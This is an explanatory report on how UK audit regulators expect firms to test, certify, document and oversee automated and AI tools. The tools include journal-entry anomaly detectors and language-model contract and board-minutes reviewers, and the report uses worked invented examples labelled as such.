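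Müller and colleagues designed their method, RESHAPE, to explain errors field by field. It first ranks the journal's fields by how badly the autoencoder reconstructed them. For each of the worst fields, it uses SHAP to estimate how much every field in the journal raised or lowered that field's error. An auditor might learn that the network reconstructed a different account from the one recorded, mainly because of the user's name.

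### Why approximate explanations are acceptable

SHAP and LIME explain a model's output after it has been produced, without following the calculations inside the network. CDBF, a Swiss publisher of banking-law commentary, says their limitations include instability, possible inaccuracy and the lack of a true explanation to check their results against.

The FRC nevertheless allows XYZ to use them, because how explainable a tool must be depends on its purpose and its place in the wider audit method. XYZ's auditors use an explanation to plan their follow-up, which provides the audit evidence. A misleading explanation could lead an auditor to the wrong document, but it would not clear the journal. This reasoning would not hold for a firm that let its staff dismiss flags after reading only the explanation.

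There is some evidence that explanations make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The reviewers saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of SHAP. No version reliably improved their accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly half.

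The cases came from fraud detection, credit, health and income data, so the result may not apply to auditors. The study also measured people's final decisions, whereas XYZ's auditors use explanations to decide what evidence to collect. Still, the FRC expects firms to give audit teams strategies to reduce automation bias, and on this evidence those strategies should cover the explanations as well as the scores.

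### Rules, weights and a threshold

XYZ kept its old filters instead of replacing them with the new model, because the model can miss odd postings that a client makes regularly. XYZ therefore adds a rule that identifies any journal posted to a combination of accounts that its central technical team considers unusual, however often the client uses that combination.

Rules can also use information that the model lacks. A synthetic ledger tested by Gronewald and colleagues contained 20 entries that each settled an unrelated transaction. The nine unsupervised detectors scored each line separately, and none ranked more than one of these entries in its top 1,000. A simple check that compared each settling entry with the original, by user, text and amount, ranked all 20 in its top 1,000. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers devised the check after seeing the detectors fail,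 but it supports their advice that auditors should keep using rules-based tests for chains of documents.

A firm that has both rules and a model must decide how to combine them. Flagging a journal only when both select it produces a shorter list but loses any error that either one misses. Gronewald and colleagues combined filters with an isolation forest in this way and found 554 of 573 planted anomalies, with 1,214 false alarms. When they fed the filter results into the model instead, they found all 573, with 1,881 false alarms.

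XYZ instead combines the results into a score. Each filter gives a pass or a fail, while the model measures how unusual the journal is. XYZ sets the weight of each result and the threshold above which the audit team must follow up a journal. A journal may stay below the threshold if it fails only one rule, or if it passes every rule and is only slightly unusual by the model's measure.

The FRC gives no weights, so the figures below are invented. The tool flags any journal that scores 50 or more. Journal A moves repair costs into equipment, which inflates profit, and ABC's staff have posted similar entries late at night every week. Journal B is a small stationery purchase that a manager entered on a Saturday.

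| Test | Points available | Journal A | Journal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account pair on the firm's list of unusual pairs | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Posting outside working hours | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Model score, from 0 to 1, multiplied by 60 | 0 to 60 | 6 (score 0.10) | 18 (score 0.30) |
| Total | | 61 | 33 |
| Result | | Flagged | Not flagged |

The model rates Journal B as more unusual than Journal A, because the weekly postings have made A look routine. The rule on account pairs gets A flagged. If XYZ had given that rule 25 points instead of 40, A would have scored 46 and the team would not have had to examine it.

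In this invented scheme, the model can also flag a journal by itself, but only if it scores the journal above about 0.83. A lower threshold could fill the list with legitimate journals that are merely unusual. On the same synthetic ledger, 96 to 99 of the 100 entries ranked highest by each of five detectors were legitimate entries to rarely used accounts, such as wages, rent and utilities.

XYZ sets its weights and threshold using both theory and experiments with data. In most cases the finished tool flags about as many transactions as the old approach or fewer, though the FRC notes that this was not an aim. A shorter list saves time but is not evidence that the tool finds more fraud, because fraud is so rare that almost any change in the list's length comes from a change in the number of false alarms.

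### The journals with the wrong descriptions

XYZ trials the tool on selected audits, then requires it wherever the data are good enough and other work has not already reduced the risk of material fraud to an acceptably low level. ABC's audit team therefore checks that the ledger is complete and accurate, and that it includes each journal's date, time, poster, description, value and account references. Controls in the audit software restrict the team to the latest approved version of the tool.

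The tool selects high-risk journals, and the team must obtain enough evidence that none is fraudulent. XYZ also requires the team to understand why it was reasonable for the model to flag a journal as unusual. The team must watch for signs that the tool's assessments are systematically wrong for this client.

Some of the flagged journals have values that are uncommon for their description and time of posting. The team checks these values and finds that they are correct. The many other journals with the same description and similar posting times may therefore be the anomalous ones, even though the tool did not flag them. The team examines those journals too and finds that their descriptions are wrong, although the transactions are genuine.

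As an invented example, suppose 100 evening journals are described as "store cleaning", but 95 of them are really stock purchases of about £8,000 each and the other five are cleaning bills of about £300 each. The model learns that evening journals described as "store cleaning" are normally about £8,000, so it flags the five correct journals and passes the 95 with the wrong description.

The software worked as XYZ designed it to, and a reviewer who only checked whether each flagged journal was fraudulent would have found nothing wrong. ABC's auditors found the problem because they also had to work out why the journals were flagged. In this example, human review tests the tool's definition of normal as well as the journals it flags. It also counters automation bias by leading the auditors to entries that the tool had rated as low risk.

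The team concludes that none of the journals is fraudulent and documents its reasons. It also records why it believes no other journals have wrong descriptions. The FRC does not explain how the team established this. That is probably the hardest part, because the team had judged the ledger accurate before it ran the tool. The FRC also does not mention rerunning the tool with the corrected descriptions, although the corrections could change which other journals look unusual.

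### What the firm documents

The guidance builds on two existing standards. ISQM (UK) 1 requires a firm to document how it manages the risks of its technology. ISA (UK) 230 requires the audit file to allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the work and its conclusions. The FRC divides the documentation between a central record and the audit file, so that each team does not have to copy out the tool's whole history. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the documentation belongs in the central record.

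The table covers automated tools and techniques that use AI.

| Topic | Central record | Audit file | If a third party supplies the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Purpose, concept and broad type of technology | Brief description, version number, changes to settings, and data or prompts entered | No change |
| Suitability | Criteria for using the tool, such as the kinds of data and transactions it can handle | Assessment against those criteria, including how the team ensured complete and accurate data | No change |
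| Development | Reasons for building it, data sources and permissions, choice of model, architecture, training, bias, performance criteria and version history | None specified | Full history may be unavailable; the firm still records compliance with auditing and ethical standards, lawful data use, supported versions and update plans |
| Confidence that it works | Governance and certification, including tests | Evidence of central approval, unless the approval covers every audit | The firm may rely on independent assurance |
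| Training and support | Instructions, help with interpreting outputs, and strategies against automation bias | None specified | No change; the supplier or the firm may write the material |
| Explainability | How the design makes the tool explainable enough for its purpose | None specified | The firm judges from the information it can obtain |
| Outputs | None specified | How the team used them to reach a conclusion or plan further work | No change |

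Umesh (2026) reported in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* that the FRC has since issued separate guidance on ethical standards to help firms stay independent when they use technology, including AI.

The FRC wants documentation to be proportionate, because too much takes time away from work that improves audits. Firms may not need to put anything on the audit file about a chatbot that answers questions on the firm's own methods or a tool that drafts working papers. A team also needs less documentation when it uses a language model for research and checks every output against the cited sources.

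The version number in the table may not be enough to identify how the neural network behaved in a given audit. If XYZ retrains the network for each client, two audits could use the same version of the tool and get different behaviour from it. A later reviewer who wanted to reproduce ABC's list would probably need the trained network, or at least its training data and settings, and the FRC does not specifically ask firms to keep either.

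The central record also covers five principles that the UK government has set for AI:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

A firm needs a separate entry for a principle only if it has not addressed that principle under another topic or in a firm-wide policy. For example, XYZ's bias test could support fairness, and its certification process could support accountability. Contestability is harder to apply to a journal detector. It might let a bookkeeper challenge a suspicion prompted by a flag, but the FRC does not explain what contestability would require.

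### Relying on someone else's assurance

XYZ built its own tool, so it had access to the design and the tests, but a firm that buys a tool may have access to neither. The FRC lets such a firm rely on independent assurance that the tool operates as intended. An assurance opinion can also help show that the supplier used its training data lawfully or can withstand cyber attacks. If the supplier updates the tool continuously, without version numbers, the firm should document how it ensures that the tool remains suitable.

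Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, warned that firms might struggle to obtain this assurance. Suppliers and reviewers use the term "AI assurance" for many different activities, so an audit firm would have to check that a report covered the risks that concern the firm. When ICAEW published her comments in July 2025, independent assurance reports were not yet available for the foundation models behind many generative AI tools.

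Even a good report may omit detection rates, as the public summaries of MindBridge's reviews do. A firm could rely on assurance that a detector works as its supplier intended without knowing how many planted errors it finds. Read literally, the FRC's guidance would accept this for a third-party tool, but a firm that builds its own should record the criteria it uses to measure performance.

### No minimum detection rate

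The FRC does not claim that XYZ's choices are the best or the only reasonable ones, and it accepts no liability to anyone who relies on the document. An audit firm could depart from the example and still comply with the standards. But the FRC says the documentation guidance clarifies its expectations, so a firm that leaves something out would be wise to record why.

The example gives no performance figures, such as how many planted errors XYZ's tool found or how many false alarms it raised. The FRC also does not say what result would have made XYZ abandon the tool. A tool that missed half the planted errors could have gone through the same steps. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, called the guidance a positive first step but said firms wanted more practical examples.

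A single minimum detection rate might not help much, because a tool could reach it by finding one easy type of error. Gronewald and colleagues propose a measure that gives credit for each type of anomaly only up to its fair share of the list. If the list has 100 places and there are five common types, each type can earn credit for at most 20 hits. On the largest ledger, the three detectors that found almost nothing but unused accounts scored at most 0.23 out of 1, while one with fewer hits across more types scored at least 0.28.

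Separate results for each error type can also show failures that a total would hide. Three detectors found every planted posting to a previously unused account on the three smaller ledgers. When the researchers planted the unused account on the other side of the entry, no detector placed more than 15% of those postings in its first 100. The encoding that gave each new account its own column did not cover that side. A firm in XYZ's position could plant both kinds of error and include a separate detection rate for each in its performance criteria, but the FRC leaves the choice of criteria to the firm.

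## How six large UK audit firms approve their tools

In 2024 the FRC examined how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) decide that a tool is fit for use. Its *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) reports that all six had a process for testing tools before release, but none formally measured whether its tools improved audits.

The FRC asked the firms for information in April 2024, met each one that summer and gave them feedback in the autumn. It read their policies and templates and observed how the approval process worked for a small sample of tools. The review, published in June 2025, describes the firms' practices in 2024 and relies heavily on their own accounts. The FRC reports no detection tests of its own and does not say which firm followed which practice. It offers the practices as examples for firms to consider, not as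 requirements.

### From business case to release

At most of these firms, anyone in the audit practice could propose a tool. All six required a formal business case, with approvals, before building or buying software. They preferred to take tools from their global networks. If the network had nothing suitable, most would rather build a tool than buy one, partly because building gave them more control over the design.

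When the firms bought tools, all six looked at the supplier's controls and data security, sometimes by reading an independent assurance report. One firm said it might run pilots with several suppliers before choosing. Such pilots would be a good way to see which product finds the most errors planted in the same ledger, but the FRC does not describe what the firm compared.

Specialists in audit methodology normally joined the design work early, and most firms recorded their sign-off. Most firms also recorded whether auditors would use the tool to assess risk, to obtain evidence about the figures themselves, or both. If a tool only helps to assess risk, the audit team must still collect further evidence.

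Before release, each firm tested whether the tool worked as intended and produced reliable output from its input data. Testers might compare the output with what they expected, or review the tool's logic or code. The comparison works well for software that recalculates depreciation or flags weekend postings, because a tester can work out the right answer in advance. An anomaly detector is harder to test this way because, as with the separate validation code in MindBridge's review, scores that matched the expected ones would show only that the software follows its design.

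The FRC does not report that any firm planted errors to test its tools or set a minimum recall. Most firms applied the same process to every centrally certified tool, whatever its risk. At those firms, a tool that flags suspicious journal entries would not automatically have faced a harder test than a depreciation calculator.

The certification templates varied in what they recorded. Only two firms used them to record a tool's limitations, such as when auditors should not use it. The others said they covered limitations in training and guidance. Three firms recorded the supporting IT controls, which help keep a tool working properly after release. All six said audit teams must check the completeness and accuracy of the data they enter, but some templates did not state this.

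Firms often piloted a tool before full release. Some started with lower-risk audits that did not involve public interest entities, a category that includes listed companies, banks and certain insurers. This limits the damage from a faulty tool and shows whether auditors can operate it. It is a weak test of whether the tool detects misstatements, because lower-risk audits probably contain fewer of them.

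Most firms then added the tool to a list of certified tools that staff could consult. They generally relied on preventive controls, such as blocking unauthorised downloads and removing outdated software from staff devices, rather than monitoring whether teams used only authorised, current versions.

### Recertification and retirement

Most firms recertified a tool only when they changed it. They usually relied on the tool's owner, the person at the firm responsible for it, to recognise when a change required recertification. Two firms asked UK owners to confirm every year whether there had been any significant changes or problems and whether the central documents were still up to date. One firm set a maximum of three years between certifications for every tool. The FRC welcomed this limit because even a tool that never changes can become inconsistent with the firm's audit methods.

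Reviewing a tool again only when its software changes suits a calculator better than an anomaly detector. Suppose a retailer installs a new accounting system that automatically posts thousands of journals overnight. The detector's code hasn't changed, so its owner has no change to report. But overnight posting, which used to be a warning sign, is now routine. The owner might learn of the problem only if the audit team noticed and reported it.

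Some firms had written policies for retiring tools. The FRC expected firms to retire few tools, but thought newer technology might make retirement more common and encouraged firms to prepare for it.

| Practice in 2024 | Firms, out of six |
|---|---|
| Formal business case before building or buying | 6 |
| Test of function before release | 6 |
| Supporting IT controls recorded in the certification template | 3 |
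| Limitations recorded in the certification template | 2 |
| UK owner and UK-level certification for tools from the global network | 2 |
| Annual confirmation by the tool's owner | 2 |
| Maximum of three years between certifications | 1 |
| Use of key tools reported against targets | 1 |
| Formal measurement of the effect on audit quality | 0 |

### Certification had not caught up with AI

By 2024 some firms were already deploying machine-learning tools that could search every journal or revenue transaction for unusual patterns. The firms acknowledged that their certification processes might not cover the additional risks of AI, and they planned to expand or change those processes. The FRC urged them to do so as soon as possible because auditors were already using the tools. A machine-learning tool certified at that time might have passed only the checks that its firm had designed for ordinary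 software.

The FRC suggested adding checks on the underlying model's source and version, its training data, possible bias and whether auditors can understand the output. In the FRC's fictional example, XYZ LLP makes most of these checks, and none of them requires a detection rate.

### Why testing before release is not enough

After release, firms mainly counted how many audit teams used their more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. The FRC found a lack of formal monitoring of how automated tools, with or without AI, affected audit quality, though firms sometimes considered tools when they investigated the causes of good or bad audits. The headline of Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) mentions only AI and omits that the finding was about formal monitoring.

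A better test before release would not fill this gap. It can show how software performs on the tester's data, but audit quality also depends on the client's data and on what the auditors do with the output.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm's clients have 100 material misstatements in their ledgers and the firm's old approach would find 50. A new tool flags 80% of planted errors in testing, so the firm replaces the old approach with it and expects to find 80. On live audits, however, teams load incomplete data that leave out 10 misstatements. The tool flags 80% of the remaining 90, or 72. The auditors then wrongly dismiss a quarter of those 72 and find 54, only four more than with the old approach. If they wrongly dismissed half, they would find 36, fewer than with the old approach. In both cases, the tool would still have flagged 80% of the planted errors in the test before release.

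KPMG UK's Jefferis disagreed that the effect was easy to quantify and called it a "subjective matter" in a June 2025 news story reproduced by caalley, a website for Indian chartered accountants. Jefferis said that KPMG carefully monitored the adoption of all its tools and was close to its target of giving every auditor AI to use on every engagement. But adoption is a poor measure of quality, because in the invented example every team could use the tool on every audit and still find fewer misstatements than before.

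Jefferis is right that the effect is hard to measure. Inspection grades are too coarse to isolate one tool's effect. According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), inspectors graded 20 KPMG audits in 2025/26, so a single audit moves the firm's result by five percentage points.

A firm could still count how many misstatements its teams find by following up flags. When a misstatement is discovered later, the firm could check what score the tool had given it and, if the tool had flagged it, why the team dismissed the flag. Neither measure would establish recall, but both could reveal problems that would not show up in a test before release.

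Firms can also use their own inspection results. KPMG reviewed 97 engagements in 2025. The FRC's summary of the firm's results, which the FRC did not verify, includes findings about how teams ran data analytics routines, how they tested the data used to select journals, and what evidence they obtained about high-risk entries. If KPMG linked such findings to the tool and version each team had used, it could see whether certain tools were associated with more problems. That would not prove that the tools caused the problems, because teams may choose different tools for riskier clients, but it would suggest which tools to investigate.

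### Older tools, one-off tools and tools certified abroad

At some firms, certain tools that were in use before formal certification was introduced had never gone through it. The firms told the FRC that they had tested these tools when they first deployed them, though the records might be less formal. Because most firms recertified a tool only after a change, an old tool that nobody updates could stay outside the process indefinitely. A three-year limit would prevent this if the firm also applied it to older tools.

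Audit teams also write their own routines for a single client, mostly data analytics in software such as Alteryx, SQL or Python. The team usually has to certify the routine itself. Some firms let teams do the same for any tool used by only a "small number" of teams. Most firms required a form explaining why the routine was reliable and suitable, which the team kept on the audit file. But the FRC found that some forms seemed optional or lacked instructions on when to use them, and the remaining firms were still developing their process.

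A small mistake in such a routine can make it miss journals it should flag. If a team's routine for finding weekend journals reads dates in the American order, it will treat a journal dated Sunday 6 April 2025 (06/04/2025) as Wednesday 4 June and fail to flag it. Central certification of the programming software would not prevent this, because the mistake is in the team's instructions. The FRC therefore expects teams to assess the routine itself, even if the firm has certified the software they used to write it.

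The people who write one-off routines know the client's data, and an inspector can find the team's assessment on the audit file without asking for central records. But the same team may write, test and rely on the routine under the same deadline. Two firms reduced this risk by giving teams standard versions of common routines to adapt to each client.

Most of the six firms used a certification process set by their global network, but they differed in how they handled the network's tools in the UK. Some put these tools through full UK certification, relying partly on the global work, while others did no additional testing. The latter said that the UK firm would typically have contributed to the global tests.

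The FRC considers a UK-level check effective because global testers may not have covered UK matters such as data confidentiality or audit methods. A UK owner could accept the global evidence that the calculations are correct and focus on whether auditors may use the client's data in the tool. The FRC also wants firms to establish who monitors a global tool after release, since the UK firm and the network could each assume the other is doing it.

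In the audit of an international group, an overseas team may use a tool that is on neither the global nor the UK list. The UK team leading the audit would then generally have to understand and review the overseas firm's certification of the tool. Only one of the six firms explicitly covered this situation in its certification policy.

### What has changed since 2024

According to the caalley story, the FRC said firms had begun to modernise their oversight since the review started. PwC has since made some progress on audit tools supplied by its network. In July 2026, the FRC praised PwC for reviewing in detail how the network managed risks to those tools, and for assessing whether the network's monitoring gave the UK firm enough assurance. These checks are useful for tools certified elsewhere, although the FRC did not say that PwC measured the tools' effect on audits.

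The evidence is less clear for the six firms as a group. The FRC's 2025/26 inspections of their quality management systems covered technology, including how firms identified gaps, monitored appropriate use and trained staff. The FRC published no significant finding about technology at any of the six, which is mildly encouraging but does not show that the firms have closed the gaps. It publishes only the most significant findings for each firm, and it discusses the deployment of new audit tools as a development across the market, not as a finding against individual firms.

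The FRC's discussion of the market suggests that the six firms may not have finished adapting their certification to AI. The FRC says that AI-enabled techniques such as transaction scoring are increasingly common in the audits it inspects, and that certification and monitoring need to evolve with the technology. It does not report that any of the six has finished doing so or now formally measures the effect of its tools, and no such announcement from the firms has been found. The FRC plans a further thematic review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in audits.

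### Inspection and enforcement findings

The FRC made a serious finding about the use of data analytics on one of the 20 EY audits it inspected in 2025/26. The audit team had analysed every transaction in a material revenue stream and found material differences between the journals for money owed by customers and the journals for cash. It did not have adequate evidence of how it had tested a significant portion of the journals behind those differences.

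The FRC did not name the software or say whether it used AI. It described a weakness in the team's follow-up and did not suggest that the software made a mistake. A firm could have certified the software properly and still had this problem on a live audit.

Journal testing was one of the six areas inspectors examined most often across 116 audits in 2025/26, but it is not on the FRC's list of the most significant areas with findings. This is modest evidence that teams generally tested journals acceptably, though it provides little information about their tools' detection rates.

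The FRC's 2026 guidance on newer AI tools lists certification as one way to reduce their risks. The FRC did not issue the guidance in response to identified deficiencies in audit quality, according to *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* (Barbour, 2026). Barbour is a policy director at ICAS, the professional body for chartered accountants in Scotland.

We found no UK enforcement case that was mainly about the failure or misuse of a detection tool. The FRC's latest annual enforcement review, published in July (FRC, 2026), highlighted firms' systems and controls as one of its themes, which could include a case about a tool. Such a case might also appear in one of the FRC's individual decision notices.

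Inspectors may have criticised other tools in private. The law makes reports on individual audits confidential, and the FRC's *Key Findings and Good Practice Report* (2025) anonymises the findings it takes from them. An audit firm and its client could therefore know that inspectors had found a problem with a tool, while other firms using it did not.

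## UK guidance on generative and agentic AI in audits

On 30 March 2026 the FRC published guidance on using large language models in audits. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026) calls it the first from any audit regulator. These models write text, which can be wrong in many more ways than the score that XYZ LLP's journal-testing tool gives each journal. US guidance on bank models excludes generative AI.

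The UK guidance explains how a firm can gain enough confidence in a tool to use it. It does not approve any model or product, and the firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for the audit.

Generative AI produces content in response to prompts. Agentic AI carries out several steps towards a goal and has some freedom to decide how. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists current and potential uses in audits, including matching supporting documents to sampled transactions, summarising minutes, classifying contracts and automating certain audit procedures.

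Eight audit firms had representatives in the working group behind the guidance, which is aimed at the central teams that develop these tools. The FRC has since reconsidered that focus. Ramana McConnon, its head of assurance technology, told a conference that the focus was too narrow because most firms buy their tools, according to DataSnipper's *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*. DataSnipper, which sells software to auditors, hosted the conference.

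### Three risks to an audit

The first risk is deficient output, where the tool produces a poor result. In the FRC's example, an auditor prompts a tool to assess a client's controls one at a time and then combine the results, but the prompt does not mention weaknesses that several controls share. If the same manager approves payments, payroll changes and new suppliers, the tool might rate each control as sound and the whole system as strong, even though one dishonest manager could defeat all three.

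A language model's output can also contain invented, missing or distorted information, faulty reasoning or contradictions. In an agentic tool, a mistake in one step becomes input to the next. If a task has ten steps, each correct 98% of the time, and errors occur independently, only about 82% of runs will be error-free.

Misuse of output means the tool produces a good result but the auditor uses it wrongly. For example, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises any it finds. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract and never looks for obligations that might require a provision. A provision is an amount the company must recognise for a probable future cost.

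Non-compliant methodology means that the firm's methods allow an approach that fails to meet auditing standards, even if the tool works and staff follow their instructions. The FRC notes that an AI procedure may cover every item in a population but provide weaker evidence about each item than a traditional test. For example, a model might read 5,000 sales contracts and find nothing unusual in 4,900, and the firm's manual might let teams treat those 4,900 as tested even though nobody has checked whether the company delivered the goods or the customers paid.

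The FRC allows an AI procedure to be less persuasive than the one it replaces, as long as the firm does not overstate how persuasive the new procedure is and the audit as a whole still meets the standards.

### Testing a model that the firm cannot inspect

To certify a tool, a firm would normally examine its inputs and design as well as its outputs, as XYZ could with the neural network it built. But most firms get their language models from outside suppliers, who may not disclose the training data or how the model works.

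The FRC does not forbid firms to use a model they cannot inspect, but says that output tests may then matter more. This makes the choice of tests especially important, because a language model that reads one contract correctly may still misread another that states the same terms in different words.

The FRC lists four kinds of case that a firm may test. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of case | Reason for testing it | Example for a tool that reads sales contracts |
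|---|---|---|
| Expected use | Auditors will mostly use the tool this way | A standard two-year service contract |
| Edge cases | The tool may fail on unusual or extreme material | A 400-page contract with twelve amendments |
| Diverse cases | Testers cannot easily predict where an opaque tool will do badly | Construction, software and shipping contracts that use different words for a refund |
| Known weaknesses | Testers already suspect a problem, such as overconfidence | A clause too vague to support any conclusion |

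Many of these tests need human judgement, because a summary can be partly right. The FRC suggests that testers apply structured criteria to make their judgements more consistent. For instance, before running the tool, they could list ten matters a good summary must include, then count how many the tool's summary contains. McConnon said the FRC might issue separate guidance on this kind of evaluation.

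A firm can test prompts in advance if specialists have already written them, but not if auditors write their own during an audit. Third-party assurance may also be useful, but the firm may still need to run its own tests for its intended use. If a firm further trains a purchased model on its own data, it may no longer be able to rely on the supplier's tests.

### Certification for one use, with no pass mark

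The FRC assumes that firms certify a tool for a particular use. A firm that has certified a model to summarise minutes would need to certify it again before auditors used it to look for revenue risks in contracts. Firms can define uses broadly to reduce the number of certifications, but each one may then require more work.

The FRC suggests several reasons to recertify a tool, including a materially different use, poor performance, new auditing standards and the passage of time. Most of the six large firms in the FRC's 2025 review recertified a tool only when they changed it.

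The FRC does not require perfect accuracy. McConnon said that firms' two most common questions were how much review they needed and what accuracy was acceptable. The FRC gives no number for either, because the tolerance for errors depends on what auditors will do with the output and what else might catch an error.

The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of poor output if the AI procedure reduces the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion more than the alternatives would. An auditor who picks 25 contracts at random from 5,000 and reads them perfectly will find, on average, one in 200 of the misstated contracts. A tool that reads all 5,000 could make many mistakes and still lead the auditor to more of them.

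A firm can combine four kinds of safeguard: the tool's design, certification, staff training and rules, and human review. Stronger safeguards of one kind can justify weaker ones of another. DataSnipper reports that McConnon said firms planning very thorough review "can probably tolerate a greater degree of errors when testing". For example, if a tool gets 10 outputs in 100 wrong and reviewers catch 8, 2 errors remain in the audit. The same number remain if another tool gets 4 in 100 wrong and a lighter review catches 2.

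This calculation depends on knowing how many errors the reviewers will catch, but the FRC does not explain how to measure that. A firm that overestimates the number will certify a tool that makes too many errors.

If auditors write their own prompts, central tests are a weaker guide to how the tool will perform on a live audit, so its output may need more review. A library of tested prompts reduces this problem but limits what auditors can do with the tool. The FRC suggests tighter control of prompts where small changes in wording alter the results, where testing covered only a few prompts, or where reviewers may not reliably spot errors. Training can teach staff when not to use a tool, how to write prompts for it and how to guard against automation bias.

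As a rough guide, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends about 3/q checks without an error before skipping review altogether, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. A firm that would accept an error rate of 1% would therefore need about 300 correct outputs in a row. The paper applies this rule to each kind of task separately, much as the FRC ties certification to a use.

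A firm that sets its own tolerance may have to defend it later. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expects that in an investigation the FRC would want records of why the firm chose the tool, how the firm tested it, how far the audit team used it, how the team reviewed the output and why the team considered the results reliable. Inspections have so far provided little evidence of what the FRC would find adequate. According to McConnon, inspections run about a year behind, and firms first used generative AI mostly for general productivity.

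### The contract-review tool

The guidance includes two fictional examples, and ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) recommends that auditors start with them. The example most relevant to misstatement is a tool that helps auditors test revenue.

Companies often have to judge how much revenue a contract has earned and when. A manufacturer might sell a machine with three years of maintenance for a single price. If it records the whole price when it delivers the machine, it overstates that year's revenue. Auditors usually test a sample of contracts for errors like this, and the firm in the FRC's example wants to sample the contracts most likely to contain them.

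The tool works in five steps:

1. It splits each contract into sections and gives every section a fixed reference.
2. A language model follows a prewritten prompt to extract certain content. Some of this is a warning sign in itself, such as a bonus, a refund, a contingent payment or a very long term.
3. The model evaluates the content that needs judgement, using a separate prompt for each issue. It considers, for example, whether the contract contains distinct promises to the customer, or whether the customer gains control of the goods or services over time.
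4. A separate calculator combines the results into a risk score.
5. Contracts that score above a threshold become the sample, and auditors test them. They can see which warning signs the tool found in each contract.

The firm separates extraction from evaluation because a model may perform worse when one prompt contains many tasks. The model must cite the section that supports each finding, which makes fabrication less likely and lets an auditor check the source. It also has access to the firm's technical material, and its prompts instruct it to refer uncertain points to an auditor.

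A single missed phrase can remove a contract from the sample. Suppose the threshold is 50 points, and the manufacturer's contract scores 20 for a bonus, 15 for its length and 30 for doubts about its separate promises. Its total is 65, so the auditors test it. If the contract calls the bonus a "success fee" and the model fails to detect it, the total falls to 45 and the contract drops out of the sample.

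The FRC identifies four ways in which the output could be deficient, and the firm designs and tests the tool with each in mind.

| Possible failure | Design | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for the wrong content | Audit and accounting specialists advise the prompt writers | The firm tests the model with each prompt separately |
| The model misses content or extracts the wrong content | The model must cite numbered sections and has enough capacity for long contracts | Testers use contracts from different sectors, with different terminology and varying numbers of warning signs |
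| The model evaluates the content wrongly | The prompts contain criteria, and the model can consult technical material | Testers include ambiguous clauses to see whether the model asks for help |
| The weights or threshold are wrong | Specialists advise on both | Testers check which real and hypothetical combinations of warning signs exceed the threshold |

The firm then tests the whole tool on a varied and representative set of contracts.

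### How good the contract tool must be

To decide how well the tool must perform, the firm works backwards from the audit opinion. It starts with the assurance it needs that revenue is free of material misstatement, then subtracts what its other procedures provide. The contract procedure must provide the rest. How much assurance that procedure provides depends on how well the tool selects risky contracts and how thoroughly auditors test them. The firm compares the tool with other ways of choosing a risk-based sample before setting the performance threshold.

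The FRC describes this as a matter of professional judgement and gives no figures. An invented example shows what the firm is trying to estimate. A client has 1,000 contracts, and revenue is misstated on 20 of them. Sixteen of the 20 contain enough warning signs to exceed the threshold if the model reads them correctly, and it reads 14 of those 16 correctly. A test of the model's reading would give a success rate of 88% (14 of 16). The tool's recall is lower, at 70% (14 of 20), because it also counts the four misstated contracts that don't contain enough of the warning signs the firm chose to look for.

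The firm in the example relies on its specialists' experience to judge how well the warning signs indicate risk. The FRC does not mention a backtest on contracts with known revenue misstatements. Such a test would measure recall directly, though many firms may have too few of these contracts to run one. The tool would miss a side letter that the client's sales director kept out of the files.

Auditors consider whether the tool's results fit what they know about the client, and they watch for signs of problems while testing the selected contracts. They do not check whether the tool was right to select or omit each contract. The FRC therefore argues that the model's performance in testing is a good proxy for its performance on live audits. This is reasonable if the client's contracts resemble those used to test the model, but the contracts of a client in an unusual industry may not.

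Signs of a problem may also be hard to see, because auditors look closely only at the contracts the tool selected. A firm could add a random sample of low-scoring contracts, but, as with unflagged journals, a sample of practical size would reveal a problem only if it were fairly common.

Relying on the model to refer clauses to a person is an imperfect safeguard for a similar reason. The FRC warns that a language model can sound confident when it is wrong, and a model that misreads a clause with high confidence will not flag it. The FRC also suggests that a second model could review the first one's work. This should catch some errors, but both models may make the same mistake. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) offers evidence of this from debt covenants (the conditions that lenders impose on borrowers) in US companies' annual reports.

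A tool like this might also uncover information useful to the client's managers, such as which customers have unusually generous terms. In non-authoritative guidance published on 16 November 2026, the FRC explained how sharing AI-derived insights can threaten an auditor's independence, particularly when the work behind them is not part of the audit (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*).

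### When an auditor must still read the source

The other example is a tool that uses board minutes to help auditors identify risks. It summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year and combines the results, citing the minutes throughout. The firm still requires an auditor to read the minutes.

Citations help an auditor check what the summary contains, but not what it leaves out. If the board discussed a lawsuit in March and the summary omits it, every citation could be correct and the auditor would still not know about it. Somebody has to read the March minutes to find the omission.

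The firm considered whether a more complex tool might make it unnecessary for an auditor to read the minutes. It doubted that current models would be consistent enough and thought reading the minutes was a more efficient way to gain confidence. Because an auditor will read everything, the firm can certify the tool with more errors than it would otherwise accept. McConnon expects that the amount of review could be very different within a few years.

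### How well reviewers catch AI errors

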